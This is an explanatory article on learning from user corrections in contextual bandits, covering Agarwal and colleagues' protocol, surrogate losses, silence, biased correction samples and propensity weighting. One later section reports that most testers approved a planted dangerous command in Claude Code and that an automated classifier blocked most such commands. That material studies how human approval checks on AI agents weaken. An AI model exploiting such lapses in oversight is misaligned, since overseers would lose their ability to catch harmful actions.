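# Learning from corrections that users give only when a recommendation is bad

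## The problem: the learner sees what the user wanted only after a poor suggestion

Many systems that make suggestions let the user overrule them. Someone typing on a phone can ignore the proposed word and type another, and a driver can take the wheel from an automated car. Such a correction is more informative than a rating because it shows what the person wanted instead. But users choose when to give corrections, and mostly do so when the system has done badly. *Leveraging User-Triggered Supervision in Contextual Bandits* (Agarwal, Gentile and Marinov, 2023) called these corrections user-triggered supervision and gave a first mathematical account of how a system can learn from them.

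The main example is next-word prediction. A user has typed "I'll be there" and the keyboard suggests "soon". If the user taps the suggestion, the system earns a reward, which might be 1 for an accepted word or might measure the time the tap saved. If the user ignores it and types "tonight", the reward is zero, but the system records the word it should have shown. These typed words are hard to use well because they appear mainly after poor suggestions, and the log doesn't show what the user would have typed in all the other rounds.

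### Supervised learning and contextual bandits

In supervised learning, a developer trains a model on examples labeled with the right answer. A keyboard's next-word model can start out this way, since ordinary text supplies plenty of examples in which each word is the right answer for the words before it. The data collected once people are using the keyboard are less informative, because the log records whether the user accepted each suggestion but not how they would have reacted to any other word.

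The standard model of learning from such a log is the contextual bandit (a "bandit" is a slot machine, whose player learns only about the arm they pull). In each round the learner observes a situation, called the context, picks one action out of a fixed number K, and observes the reward of that action only. *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs* (Alon, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2015) uses the usual example of online advertising, in which a website shows a visitor one of K advertisements and observes only whether the visitor clicked on that one.

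The learner looks for a good policy, which is a rule that maps each context to an action. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) fixes a class of policies, Π, in advance and compares the learner only with the best policy in that class. It measures the learner by its regret, which is the total reward that the best policy would have collected minus the total the learner collected. A learner that keeps making the same mistakes has regret proportional to the number of rounds, T. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. For example, regret of order √T is about 100 over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, or 0.01 per round.

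The learner has to explore, which means choosing some actions to gain information rather than to maximise expected reward. A keyboard that always suggests the word it currently ranks highest never learns that another word would have done better. The simplest remedy is to pick the apparent best action most of the time and a random action with some small probability. *An Empirical Evaluation of Federated Contextual Bandit Algorithms* (2023) describes this method among others.

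An unmodified contextual bandit algorithm can be applied to next-word prediction, with acceptance of the suggestion as the reward. But it doesn't use the word the user types after rejecting a suggestion, which is close to a supervised label.

### One round of the protocol

Agarwal and colleagues therefore add the correction to the bandit model. A round t goes as follows.

1. The learner observes a context $x_t$. For a keyboard this is the preceding text, perhaps with information about the user's writing style.
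2. The learner picks an action $a_t$ from the K available ones, such as one of the plausible next words that a base model proposes.
3. The user then either stays silent or corrects. After silence the learner observes a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1, a random draw that depends on the context and the action. After a correction the learner observes $r_t = 0$ together with $\bar a(x_t)$, the action that the user wanted.

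Silence here means any round without a correction, so a user who accepts a suggested word is silent. Someone who taps "soon" has shown that "soon" was acceptable, but might have typed "shortly" if the keyboard had suggested nothing. In such a round, the learner observes the reward but not $\bar a(x_t)$.

The user decides whether to correct the learner based on the context and the learner's action, using a rule the learner does not know. The learner can influence this decision, since a terrible suggestion presumably draws more corrections than a good one, but cannot control it.

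The last ingredient is a surrogate loss, $\Delta(a, a'; x)$, a known measure from 0 to 1 of how far action a is from action a′ in context x. For words, Agarwal and colleagues propose distance in an embedding, which places words with similar uses near each other in a space of numbers. *Are Some Words Worth More than Others?* (2020), an earlier work on evaluating language models, scores predicted words with 50-dimensional embeddings. It counts a prediction as correct if it is close enough to the intended word, on the theory that a person choosing from a list of suggestions may still get their message across with a synonym. An exact-match score would count "shortly" in place of "soon" as an error.

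One correction gives the learner information about all K candidates, whereas a reward is evidence about a single action. This is because the learner can compute the surrogate loss for itself. Once the user has typed "tonight", the learner can work out how far each candidate was from "tonight", including the ones it never showed.

The protocol also assumes that what the user wanted, $\bar a(x)$, depends only on the context and not on what the learner suggested, though it may be random. The model therefore doesn't cover cases where a suggestion changes what people want to write.

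### Two objectives in different units

Agarwal and colleagues argue that the typed word and a reward have no common unit, which is an obstacle to converting the word into a reward and running an ordinary bandit algorithm. Suppose the reward reflects the time a user takes to enter a word. When the user rejects "soon" and types "tonight", it is reasonable to assume that suggesting "tonight" would have been quickest. But the correction doesn't show how much time "later" would have saved, because it gives a distance between words and no way to convert that distance into seconds.

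Measurements of real typing suggest that the gap matters in practice. *Simulating Word Suggestion Usage in Mobile Typing* (Li and Feit, 2026) compares a simulated typist with eye-tracking data from people typing on phones. Those people looked at the suggestion list and picked a word for about 18% of the words they typed, and looked without picking anything for another 38%. Picking a suggestion can take up to three times as long as pressing a key, so the right word saves no time when only one letter remains, and people sometimes don't pick a correct suggestion. A wrong suggestion can also be useful, because some typists pick a similar word and then edit it. *Neural Search Space in Gboard Decoder* (2024) lists words per minute and the share of words that users modify, during typing or afterwards, as separate measures in live tests of Gboard, Google's phone keyboard.

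So Agarwal and colleagues keep two criteria. Performance is the expected reward of a policy. Fidelity is how close the policy's actions are, on average, to what users wanted, as the surrogate loss measures it. The learner maximises the first subject to a constraint on the second:

$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r \mid x, \pi(x)\big]$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(\pi(x), \bar a(x); x)\big] \;\le\; \min_{\pi' \in \Pi} \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(\pi'(x), \bar a(x); x)\big] + \epsilon$$

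The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected surrogate loss is within a tolerance ε of the lowest in the policy class. The constraint is relative because no policy can guess every word, so a fixed limit on the loss might exclude the whole class, while a relative one always allows at least one policy. Only the policies closest to users' wishes qualify when ε = 0, but every policy qualifies when ε = 1, which makes the problem an ordinary contextual bandit.

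To illustrate the tolerance with invented numbers, suppose a keyboard has three possible policies. Policy A suggests long words, which are risky but save a lot of time when they are right. Policy C keeps its suggestions as close as possible to what people type. Policy B is between the two.

| Policy | Expected reward | Expected surrogate loss |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.42 | 0.27 |
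| C | 0.35 | 0.25 |

The lowest achievable loss is 0.25. A tolerance of 0.05 allows losses up to 0.30, which excludes A and makes B the best permitted policy. A tolerance of 0.15 permits A, which then becomes the best. The designer has to decide how much closeness to users' wishes to give up for speed, because the mathematics doesn't determine the right tolerance.

Two objectives need two regrets. Write π* for the solution of the constrained problem and $\pi_t$ for the policy that the learner uses in round t. Then

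$$\text{reward regret} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\mathbb{E}[r(\pi^*(x),x)] - \mathbb{E}[r(\pi_t(x),x)]\Big)$$

$$\text{fidelity regret} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\mathbb{E}[\Delta(\pi_t(x),\bar a(x);x)] - \mathbb{E}[\Delta(\pi^*(x),\bar a(x);x)]\Big)$$

(Agarwal and colleagues call fidelity regret "constraint regret". Their learner may also randomise among policies, and if it does, each term is an average over its choice.) Both sums compare the learner with the same policy π*, and either can be negative. In the example with a tolerance of 0.05, a learner that runs policy A for 1,000 rounds has a reward regret of −80 but a fidelity regret of 130. Running policy C instead gives 70 and −20. A learner has solved the problem only if neither sum grows in proportion to T.

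The constraint's expectations are taken over all contexts, including those in which the user says nothing. A constraint on the corrected rounds alone would be easier to check but makes less sense, because corrections depend on what the learner suggested, so a policy's score would depend on which other policy was running when the data were collected. It would also miss rounds in which the user accepts a word that is some way from the one they had in mind. However, as Agarwal and colleagues point out, the learner cannot correctly estimate the average over all contexts from the corrected rounds alone.

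This separates the problem from older work on bandits under constraints. In "bandits with knapsacks", each action uses up some of a budget, and the game ends when the budget runs out. In "conservative bandits", the learner must never do much worse than a baseline policy. The most similar problems limit the expected cost of the chosen actions, much like the fidelity constraint. But the learner observes that cost in every round, whereas here it may observe the surrogate loss only rarely.

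### The revealing action

The problem has no solution if users never reveal what they wanted, however bad the suggestions, because fidelity regret then grows in proportion to T.

A small example shows why. There is one context and two words, the surrogate loss is 0 for the right word and 1 for the wrong one, and the tolerance is below 1. One possible user wants the first word and another wants the second, but both accept every suggestion without correcting it and produce the same rewards. The learner receives identical data from either user, however many rounds it runs, so it must behave identically towards both. If it shows the first word in a share p of the T rounds, its fidelity regret is (1 − p)T with the first user and pT with the second, so it is at least T/2 with one of them.

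Agarwal and colleagues rule this case out by assuming there is a revealing action, after which the user always shows what they wanted. On a keyboard, the natural candidate is to show no suggestion. The user then has to type the word, and the learner obtains the surrogate loss of every action in that context. The revealing action may differ between contexts, as long as the learner knows which action it is in each one.

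The problem is solvable because the learner can show a blank suggestion bar, which reveals what the user wanted but saves the user no time. This revealing action gives the learner an unbiased observation, but it forfeits that round's reward. The learner can also collect corrections while it pursues rewards, though these may be biased because users choose which rounds to correct. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, in general, no algorithm can keep both regrets to order √T.

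How reasonable the assumption is depends on the application. The paper's second example is a shopper on a retail site. The context is the shopper's past behaviour and first query, the actions are products that the site might list, and the reward is the value of a click or a purchase. A shopper who finds nothing suitable types a more specific query, which serves as the correction because it indicates which product would have been right. The surrogate loss measures how similar two products are. The example is a good parallel to the keyboard, but it differs in two ways. The word a typist enters is the desired word, whereas a refined query is only evidence about the desired product. Also, the obvious revealing action is to show an empty page of results, which would inconvenience a shopper far more than a missing word suggestion inconveniences a typist, and some shoppers would presumably leave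 without revealing anything.

### Annotators' labels and feedback graphs

A company can also pay people to supply the right answers. *Warm-starting Contextual Bandits* (Zhang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2019) studies a learner that starts from expert-labelled examples and then continues with bandit feedback from users. In the paper's model, the expert examples come from the same mix of contexts that users bring, and the learner's behaviour has no effect on which contexts get a label. Corrections are different because users give them only when a recommendation is bad, so which contexts get a label depends on what the learner recommends.

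Bought labels have a different weakness. Unlike a user's corrections, they express someone else's judgement. On a content site, editors' annotations may not match how long readers stay on articles, and Zhang and colleagues treat the readers as the authority there. In translation, they treat the professional translator as the authority and user satisfaction as an imperfect stand-in. Even a small disagreement can do damage. In a two-action example, a standard bandit algorithm that starts from a large stock of slightly misaligned expert labels spends a very long time ignoring the action that users prefer.

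The other related theory, feedback graphs, covers problems between bandits and supervised learning. Each action is a node, and an arrow from action i to action j means that choosing i reveals the loss of j. An ordinary bandit has only arrows from each action to itself, while full feedback has every arrow. Alon and colleagues showed that when the graph is fixed and known in advance, its shape determines how fast a learner can learn. One of their examples has a revealing action, which incurs a full unit of loss and reveals every action's loss, while the other actions reveal nothing. Another is "apple tasting", in which an inspector learns whether an apple was good only by biting into it and so losing the sale. If every action reveals at least its own loss, regret of order √T is possible over T rounds. In a bandit with a revealing action, the rate worsens to $T^{2/3}$ if even one action no longer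 reveals its own loss. Over 10,000 rounds, $T^{2/3}$ is about 464, compared with 100 for √T.

One can draw user-triggered supervision as such a graph. For the surrogate loss, the revealing action has arrows to every action. Any other action has arrows to every action if the user corrects it, and no arrows, not even to itself, if the user stays silent. But Alon and colleagues' main results assume that the learner knows the arrows beforehand, and here it does not know whether the user will correct an action.

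Later work relaxed this assumption, so it alone would not put the problem beyond the theory. *Efficient Contextual Bandits with Uninformed Feedback Graphs* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an algorithm for contextual problems in which the learner discovers the graph only after acting, or never sees all of it, and has to predict the arrows along with the losses. But a feedback graph reveals losses in the same unit that the learner is trying to minimise, whereas a typed word does not directly measure time saved. Corrections also depend on how good the suggestion was, since users tend to reveal what they wanted because it was bad. In contrast, *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs Without the Graphs* (2016) treats a setting in which the graph stays hidden and the losses are statistically independent of it, so what the learner sees is unrelated to how well it did.

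## When users correct a system and what their silence means

Agarwal and colleagues' protocol leaves open how users decide whether to correct a suggestion. But most rounds on a reasonably good system are silent, so a lot depends on what a learner can infer from silence. Silence is evidence of a good suggestion only if users are more likely to stay silent after a good suggestion than after a bad one. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

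$$\frac{P(\text{good}\mid\text{silence})}{P(\text{bad}\mid\text{silence})} = \frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{bad})}\times\frac{P(\text{silence}\mid\text{good})}{P(\text{silence}\mid\text{bad})}$$

Suppose half of a system's suggestions are good, and users stay silent after 95% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. Silence is then 4.75 times as likely after a good suggestion as after a bad one, so it raises the probability that the suggestion was good from 50% to 83%. If users instead stay silent after 90% of the bad suggestions, the ratio is 1.06 and the probability rises only to 51%. The suggestions are equally good in both cases, so the learner needs some model of its users to interpret silence.

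### Trainers who use silence in opposite ways

If a person training a robot or software agent praises 80% of good actions and never reacts to bad ones, their silence suggests disapproval, because it divides the odds that the action was good by five. If another trainer criticises 80% of bad actions and never reacts to good ones, silence multiplies those odds by five. A learner that assigns equal probability to the two trainers should draw no conclusion from silence, because the two effects cancel.

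The learner can infer what silence means from the feedback it does receive. If nearly all of it is praise, the trainer probably praises good actions and stays silent after bad ones, so silence suggests a mistake. SABL, an algorithm that Loftin and colleagues published in 2015, is one such method. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), SABL learns better because it uses observed feedback to gather information about the trainer.

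Other methods ignore silence. In an algorithm by Celemin and Ruiz-del-Solar, which *Learning Gaussian Policies from Corrective Human Feedback* (2019) sets out step by step, the trainer can send a signal of +1 or −1 to push the learner's action in one direction or the other. The learner updates its policy only when a signal arrives. It therefore never misreads silence, but it also learns nothing from the rounds in which it did well and the trainer saw no need to step in. (Text editing has a similar ambiguity: someone who rewrites one sentence of a draft may have approved the rest or may not have read it.)

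A trainer's standards can also change during training. MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) found in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* that the numeric feedback people give an agent depends on its current policy. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) describes one such pattern, in which a trainer praises a mediocre action while it is still an improvement and criticises it once the agent can do better. This is a sensible way to teach, but a learner that assigns one fixed reward to each action cannot fit both the praise and the later criticism.

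MacGlashan and colleagues' own algorithm, COACH, instead treats feedback as an estimate of the action's advantage, meaning how much better the action is than what the current policy would do on average. An advantage shrinks as the policy improves, so the algorithm can accommodate a trainer who gradually stops giving praise. MacGlashan and colleagues showed that COACH converges to a local optimum with such feedback, and used it to teach several behaviours to a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot.

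In Agarwal and colleagues' protocol, whether a user corrects the system depends only on the context and the current action. If users become more demanding as a system improves, that assumption fails, and last year's log no longer shows which suggestions users would correct today.

### Users who are still learning what they like

The same protocol assumes that users know what they want. That seems reasonable for a typist with a word in mind, but less so for someone who opens a video app and has to watch a few things to find out what they enjoy. *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2021) models the second case. In each round the system recommends one of K items, such as a kind of video, and the user accepts or rejects it. A user who accepts receives a reward, which is a noisy measure of enjoyment that the system never sees. A rejection here doesn't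 reveal what the user would have preferred.

For each item, the user keeps an average of past enjoyment, with a margin of uncertainty on either side. If the user has accepted n recommendations in total, $n_i$ of them for item i, the margin in the basic version of the model is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\alpha \log n}{n_i}}$$

where α describes how willing the user is to explore. The user rejects an item only if the top of its range is no higher than the bottom of some other item's range. Acceptance therefore means only that the item isn't clearly worse than the alternatives, judging by the user's experience so far. At first all the ranges are wide and the user accepts almost everything, so silence is nearly worthless as evidence. A rejection is more informative, but it may rest on one unlucky experience.

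The system has to find the best item with an error probability of at most δ. If it could see the rewards, the number of interactions it needs would grow only with log(1/δ), because the chance that an average reward is misleading falls exponentially with the number of observations. With Yao and colleagues' user and α = 1, the number grows with 1/δ. Reducing δ from 1% to 0.1% therefore multiplies the number of interactions by ten with this user, whereas it would multiply it by only 1.5 if the system could see the rewards.

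The difference comes from unlucky first tries. Suppose the two best items are almost equally good, and the user already knows the second-best one well. The user then tries the best item once, and the experience falls d standard deviations below what they expect from the second-best. If d is large enough, the user starts rejecting the best item. They get no new experience of it while they reject it, so their estimate stays low. The margin widens as the user accepts other recommendations, but very slowly. With $n_i = 1$ and α = 1, the user accepts the best item again once $\sqrt{2 \log n}$ exceeds d, which happens when n reaches about $e^{d^2/2}$. That is about 90 acceptances if d is 3 and about 3,000 if d is 4.

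If enjoyment is normally distributed, the probability of such a shortfall is about $e^{-d^2/2}$, ignoring slowly varying factors. So a mishap with probability δ takes about 1/δ acceptances to undo. Until then, the system receives one acceptance followed by rejections, exactly as it would if the item were worse. To keep its chance of error below δ, a system has to wait long enough for mishaps of that probability to be undone. Yao and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do substantially better. For other values of α, the number of acceptances grows as $\delta^{-1/\alpha}$, since a more adventurous user returns to a disappointing item sooner.

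Their algorithm spends most of its time helping the user gain experience. In the first phase, it recommends an item until the user rejects it, then moves on to the next, and starts again once the user has rejected every item. This continues until the user has accepted about 2K/δ recommendations (for α = 1). Rejections are reliable from then on, so in the second phase the algorithm drops any item the user rejects. It always recommends the remaining item with the fewest acceptances, and stops when one item is left. This phase takes on the order of log(1/δ) interactions, so the 1/δ comes entirely from waiting for the user to become a good judge.

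In simulations with 100 items, the algorithm needed 20,344 interactions when the allowed probability of error, δ, was 0.01 and 40,246 when it was 0.005. It found the best item in all 1,000 test problems at both settings. A standard algorithm that treats acceptance as a reward found it in 97% of the problems at δ = 0.005, short of the required 99.5%. The simulated users in these tests followed the assumed rule exactly. When Yao and colleagues made them decide at random in a tenth of the rounds, a version that waits for several rejections before dropping an item still met its target in the cases they report. They did not test the rule on real users.

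### Users who trust the recommender

People who know their own preferences well may also accept a bad recommendation because they think the recommender knows something they don't. Komiyama and Noda (2021), in *Deviation-Based Learning*, use the example of a navigation app. The app has data on current congestion, while local drivers know the roads. A dangerous road may be empty because locals avoid it, and the app may recommend it because it is empty. If a local driver then takes another road, the app can infer that it has misjudged something about the roads, even though it never observes how good either journey was.

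The model has two routes, and the advantage of route 1 over route 2 is xθ + z. The number x describes the trip, and both the app and the driver know it. θ describes the roads, and the driver knows it but the app has to learn it. z is the effect of congestion, which only the app can see. The app tracks the interval in which θ must lie and uses the midpoint, m, as its estimate. In the simplest version, it recommends route 1 if xm + z is positive and route 2 otherwise.

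Learning stalls well before the app has determined θ exactly. Suppose a trip has x = 1 and the app has narrowed θ down to between 0.4 and 0.6, so that m = 0.5. The app recommends route 1 whenever z is above −0.5. Komiyama and Noda assume that z follows a standard normal distribution and that drivers know how the app chooses its messages. A driver sent to route 1 can therefore infer that z averages 0.51 in such cases, and expects an advantage of θ + 0.51. This is positive for every θ between 0.4 and 0.6, so the driver follows the recommendation. A driver sent to route 2 infers an average z of −1.14 and also follows, because θ − 1.14 is negative for every θ in the interval.

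The driver therefore behaves the same way whether θ is 0.4 or 0.6, so the app learns nothing. But some of its recommendations are wrong. For example, if θ is 0.6 and z is −0.55, the app recommends route 2 and the driver takes it, even though route 1 is better by 0.05.

A driver would deviate only on a trip where the roads matter so much that the app's small error about θ outweighs its knowledge of congestion. If w is the width of the app's interval, such a trip needs an x of about 1/w or more, and under a normal distribution the probability of such an x shrinks exponentially as 1/w grows. The average loss per trip is small, proportional to w², but it persists. Komiyama and Noda show that over T trips the total regret, the payoff lost by taking the worse route, grows almost in proportion to T.

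A third message solves the problem. The app tells the driver that the two routes look about equal whenever its estimate of the advantage is within some ε of zero. With ε = 0.05 in the example above, it sends this message when z is between −0.55 and −0.45. The driver then knows that z is close to −0.5, and takes route 1 if θ is above 0.5 and route 2 if it is below. Either choice lets the app discard half of its interval.

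The ordinary recommendation fails because it shows the driver that congestion favours one route, usually by enough to settle the choice. The third message shows that congestion roughly cancels out the app's estimate of the roads, so the driver chooses using their own knowledge. It also does little harm, because the app sends it only when the choice hardly matters.

In the example, the app sends the third message on about 3.5% of trips with x = 1. As the interval narrows, ε shrinks and the message becomes rarer, so each further reduction takes about 1/w trips. Each of those trips adds only about w² to the regret, so the whole stage adds about w. Every stage starts with an interval that is smaller than the last by at least a fixed proportion, so the regret added per stage shrinks at least geometrically, and total regret stays below a constant however many drivers use the app.

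Komiyama and Noda simulated 10,000 trips and averaged the results over 5,000 runs. Total regret was 11.82 with two messages and 0.127 with three. They also tried a policy that kept to two messages but used the early trips to gather information. Its regret was 3.23, higher than with three messages, because it withheld useful advice even when one route was clearly better for the driver.

Like the revealing action on a keyboard, the third message makes the user's choice show what the user knows. It also inconveniences users much less than a blank suggestion bar. However, Komiyama and Noda's result depends on drivers knowing the roads perfectly and interpreting each message correctly. Real drivers might take "about equal" to mean that they needn't think about the choice, in which case their choices would reveal little.

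Regardless of these details, Komiyama and Noda advise against measuring success by the share of users who follow recommendations, because drivers in the example follow the app even when it is wrong.

### Reports that lean towards earlier reports

Users may also defer to one another. Tang and Ho (2019), in *Bandit Learning with Biased Human Feedback*, study a site that learns the quality of its content from votes. Each user has a good experience with probability θ, the quality of the item, and then votes up or down. But users see how others have voted and lean in the same direction. These votes are ratings rather than corrections, but a shopper who sees that thousands of people bought a product might likewise hesitate to reject it.

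How much damage this does depends on what users respond to. In Tang and Ho's first model, they respond only to the share of upvotes so far. If the probability of an upvote is halfway between the item's quality and that share, the share for an item of quality 0.6 settles at 0.6, because new votes pull it back from any other value. More generally, a site that knows how its users respond to the share can calculate an item's quality from its long-run share, as long as users don't follow the crowd too closely. The site needs more votes than it would from independent users, but its regret still grows more slowly than T.

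In the second model, users also give more weight to a longer history. They treat their own experience as worth m votes and add it to the n votes already there, so that the probability of an upvote is

$$\frac{m\theta + n\rho}{m + n}$$

where ρ is the share of upvotes so far. If m = 10, a user who arrives after 990 votes gives their own experience a weight of 1%. By then the early votes have more or less fixed the outcome, including any luck in them. Tang and Ho prove that the share of upvotes converges to a random value, which follows a beta distribution with parameters mθ and m(1 − θ). For an item of quality 0.6 with m = 10, that value has a standard deviation of 0.15 even after infinitely many votes. An item of quality 0.5 would end up with the higher share about 32% of the time.

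Analysing the whole sequence of votes doesn't help either. The information that the t-th vote carries about quality falls roughly as 1/t², so all the votes together contain only a finite amount, and regret grows in proportion to T under any algorithm.

Tang and Ho's remedy is to hide the earlier votes from some users. If people who see no history report their experience honestly, the site can hide the votes from a group of early users whose share of the total shrinks toward zero as T grows, and regret again grows more slowly than T. They call this a toy example, and the result depends mostly on the assumption about honest reports. But like the third message in the navigation app, hiding votes improves the data by changing what users see before they respond.

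### How often people approve, interrupt and overlook

Coding agents produce unusually clear records of users' silence, because many ask before they act. By default, Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, originally asked users to approve each action. Users could also approve all actions in advance, and could interrupt the agent while it worked.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that more experienced users were more likely to approve everything in advance, but also interrupted the agent more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything in advance in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions. Interruptions rose from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among experienced users, where a turn is a stretch of work from the agent's start to its next stop.

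Anthropic's explanation is that newer users check each action beforehand and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The technology news site The Decoder instead emphasised that experienced users give the agent more freedom but don't intervene much more often. Both readings fit the numbers, because the interruption rate nearly doubled but experienced users still let about 91% of turns run without interrupting. The comparison is also between different groups of people, and those who reach 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the beginning, so the figures don't prove that experience changed anyone's behaviour.

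When a user approves commands one at a time, each approval is at least about a specific command. If the user has approved everything in advance, they may not have seen a given command at all, so their silence gives a learner weak evidence about that command.

Users also interrupt agents for reasons other than to correct them. Anthropic had its own model, Claude, classify 500,000 interruptions. In 32% the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7% the user had received enough help to continue alone, and in 5% the user changed the requirements partway through. A learner that treated every interruption as evidence of a bad action would be wrong in many of these cases.

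Approvals are even harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the high rate doesn't by itself show that users had stopped reading them. The company therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who coded in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the research vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it.

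Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the command. About 17% rejected it early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more earlier approval requests. An automated classifier that Anthropic was about to make the default replacement for these requests blocked 89% of the same commands.

These numbers limit how much a learner can infer from an approval. Since 86.4% of testers approved a dangerous command, an approval raises the odds that a command was safe by a factor of at most 1/0.864, or 1.16, even if testers approved every safe command. After 50 requests, the limit is about 1.05. Rejections are more informative. If testers rejected 3% of safe commands, the rate at which ordinary users reject requests of all kinds, a rejection would raise the odds that a command was dangerous by a factor of about 4.5.

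As a safeguard, a learner could assume a silence margin, a limit on how large the surrogate loss can be when a user stays silent. No useful limit would have held for these testers, because most of them did not correct the worst command they saw.

The experiment has weaknesses as evidence about ordinary users. Anthropic published it in support of a product decision, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. The decline over a session is harder to explain this way, unless testers also cared less as time went on. Ordinary users show signs of impatience too. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that bypasses permission requests, and that 62% of users had at some point either used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands.

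The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of its permission requests. Some of this gap must come from the plans themselves, since a plan can differ from what someone wanted in many ways, while most single commands are routine. But judging a plan also depends on knowing what the user is trying to achieve, which the user knows better than the agent does. An approved plan is therefore probably better evidence of what the user wanted than a long run of approved commands.

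## Why the corrections form a biased sample

Users correct only bad recommendations, so the corrected rounds differ from the rest. A learner that ignores the silent rounds because silence is hard to interpret therefore learns from a biased sample.

Statisticians call data "missing at random" if the chance that a value is missing doesn't depend on the value itself, given everything else on record. Otherwise, they are "missing not at random". *A Survey on Causal Inference for Recommendation* (2023) gives the example of film-rating websites, where high ratings are less likely to be missing than low ones. The average rating on such a site is therefore too high, and collecting more ratings in the same way doesn't lower it.

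The word a user wanted is missing from the log unless the user corrects the suggestion, and whether they do depends on that word as well as on the context and the suggestion. Suppose the system suggests "soon" after "I'll be there". A user who wanted "shortly" may accept it, while a user who wanted "tonight" will reject it. The log of corrections then contains many cases of "tonight" and few of "shortly", even if many users wanted "shortly".

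### Two policies that draw the same number of corrections

Suppose that 80% of the messages on a keyboard are routine and 20% are unusual, perhaps because they contain names or technical terms. A suggestion is an error if it differs from the word the user wanted. Users correct every error in routine messages but only half of the errors in unusual ones. Policy A errs in 10% of routine messages and 60% of unusual ones, and policy B errs in 15% and 20%. As shares of all rounds, the results are:

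| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in routine messages | 8% | 12% |
| Errors in unusual messages | 12% | 4% |
| **All errors** | **20%** | **16%** |
| Corrections in routine messages | 8% | 12% |
| Corrections in unusual messages | 6% | 2% |
| **All corrections** | **14%** | **14%** |

Policy A makes a quarter more errors than policy B, but users correct both in 14% of rounds. A larger trial would measure these equal rates more precisely without revealing the difference in errors.

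The corrections also misrepresent where A goes wrong. Routine messages account for 57% of A's corrections (8 of 14) but only 40% of its errors (8 of 20). A developer who used the corrections to decide what to fix would concentrate on routine messages, although most of the errors are in the unusual ones.

The developer also cannot use A's corrections as a test set for comparing A with other policies. If users correct only errors, A was wrong in all of the corrected rounds, so it scores zero. A policy that got 5% of those rounds right and every uncorrected round wrong would score higher.

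The two policies are invented, but Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues produced a similar distortion with film ratings in *Recommendations as Treatments* (2016). They used a partly synthetic dataset that had a rating for every user and film, so they could calculate any predictor's true error. They then revealed about 5% of the ratings, choosing the probabilities to imitate the mix of ratings that people had originally given.

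One of the artificial predictors was correct except that it turned some 1-star ratings into 5 stars. Another turned the same number of 4-star ratings into 5 stars, a much smaller mistake. The first predictor's true average error was 0.102 stars, and the second's was 0.026. On the revealed ratings alone, these errors appeared to be 0.011 and 0.173, so the worse predictor looked about 16 times better. Its mistakes were all on films that people disliked, and the revealed sample contained few of those ratings.

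### Weighting each correction by how likely it was

If users correct only half of the errors in unusual messages, an obvious fix is to count each of those corrections twice. This gives the right answer in the example, since 8% + 2 × 6% is 20% for A and 12% + 2 × 2% is 16% for B.

The general method is inverse propensity weighting. The propensity of a value is the probability that the learner observes it, and the method divides each observed value by its propensity. For a policy π that ran for N rounds, the estimate of its average surrogate loss is

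$$\hat L(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t\,:\,\text{corrected}} \frac{\Delta(\pi(x_t), \bar a(x_t); x_t)}{p_t}$$

where $p_t$ is the probability that the user reveals the wanted word in round t. A round with a propensity of 0.25 enters the sum a quarter of the time and then counts four times, so on average it counts once. Schnabel and colleagues prove that such an estimate is unbiased if no propensity is zero. In their film experiment, the weighted estimates averaged 0.102 and 0.026, which were the true values.

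Bandit algorithms already weight rewards this way. A learner that shows "later" at random in 10% of rounds can count each reward for "later" ten times, because it set the 10% probability itself. Schnabel and colleagues call this the experimental setting. In their observational setting, users help determine which data appear, for instance by choosing which films to watch and rate, so the propensities (the probabilities that each piece of data appears) have to be estimated.

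Corrections involve both kinds of probability:

$$P(\text{word revealed}) = \sum_{a} P(\text{learner shows } a) \times P(\text{user corrects} \mid x, a, \bar a(x))$$

The learner knows the first factor in each term but cannot work out the second from its log. In the example, users correct A in 30% of unusual messages. This could mean that A is wrong in 60% of them and users correct half of the errors, or that A is wrong in 30% and users correct every error. A's overall error rate is 20% in the first case and 14% in the second, but the logs look the same.

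Recommender systems have a similar difficulty. *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025) reports that researchers commonly calculate propensities from an item's popularity with a simple formula. The results depend heavily on how accurate the propensities are, and setting them remains a major challenge. For a keyboard, a word's popularity is probably an even poorer guide, because it doesn't show how often people overlook the word when it's wrong.

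Weighted estimates are noisy when propensities are small, even if the propensities are correct. Suppose a policy makes 10,000 errors and users independently correct each one with the same probability. If that probability is 50%, the weighted count of errors has a standard deviation of about 1% of the true number. If the probability is 1%, the standard deviation rises to about 10% of the true number, because the estimate rests on about 100 corrections, each weighted by 100. Capping the weights reduces the noise but brings back some of the bias.

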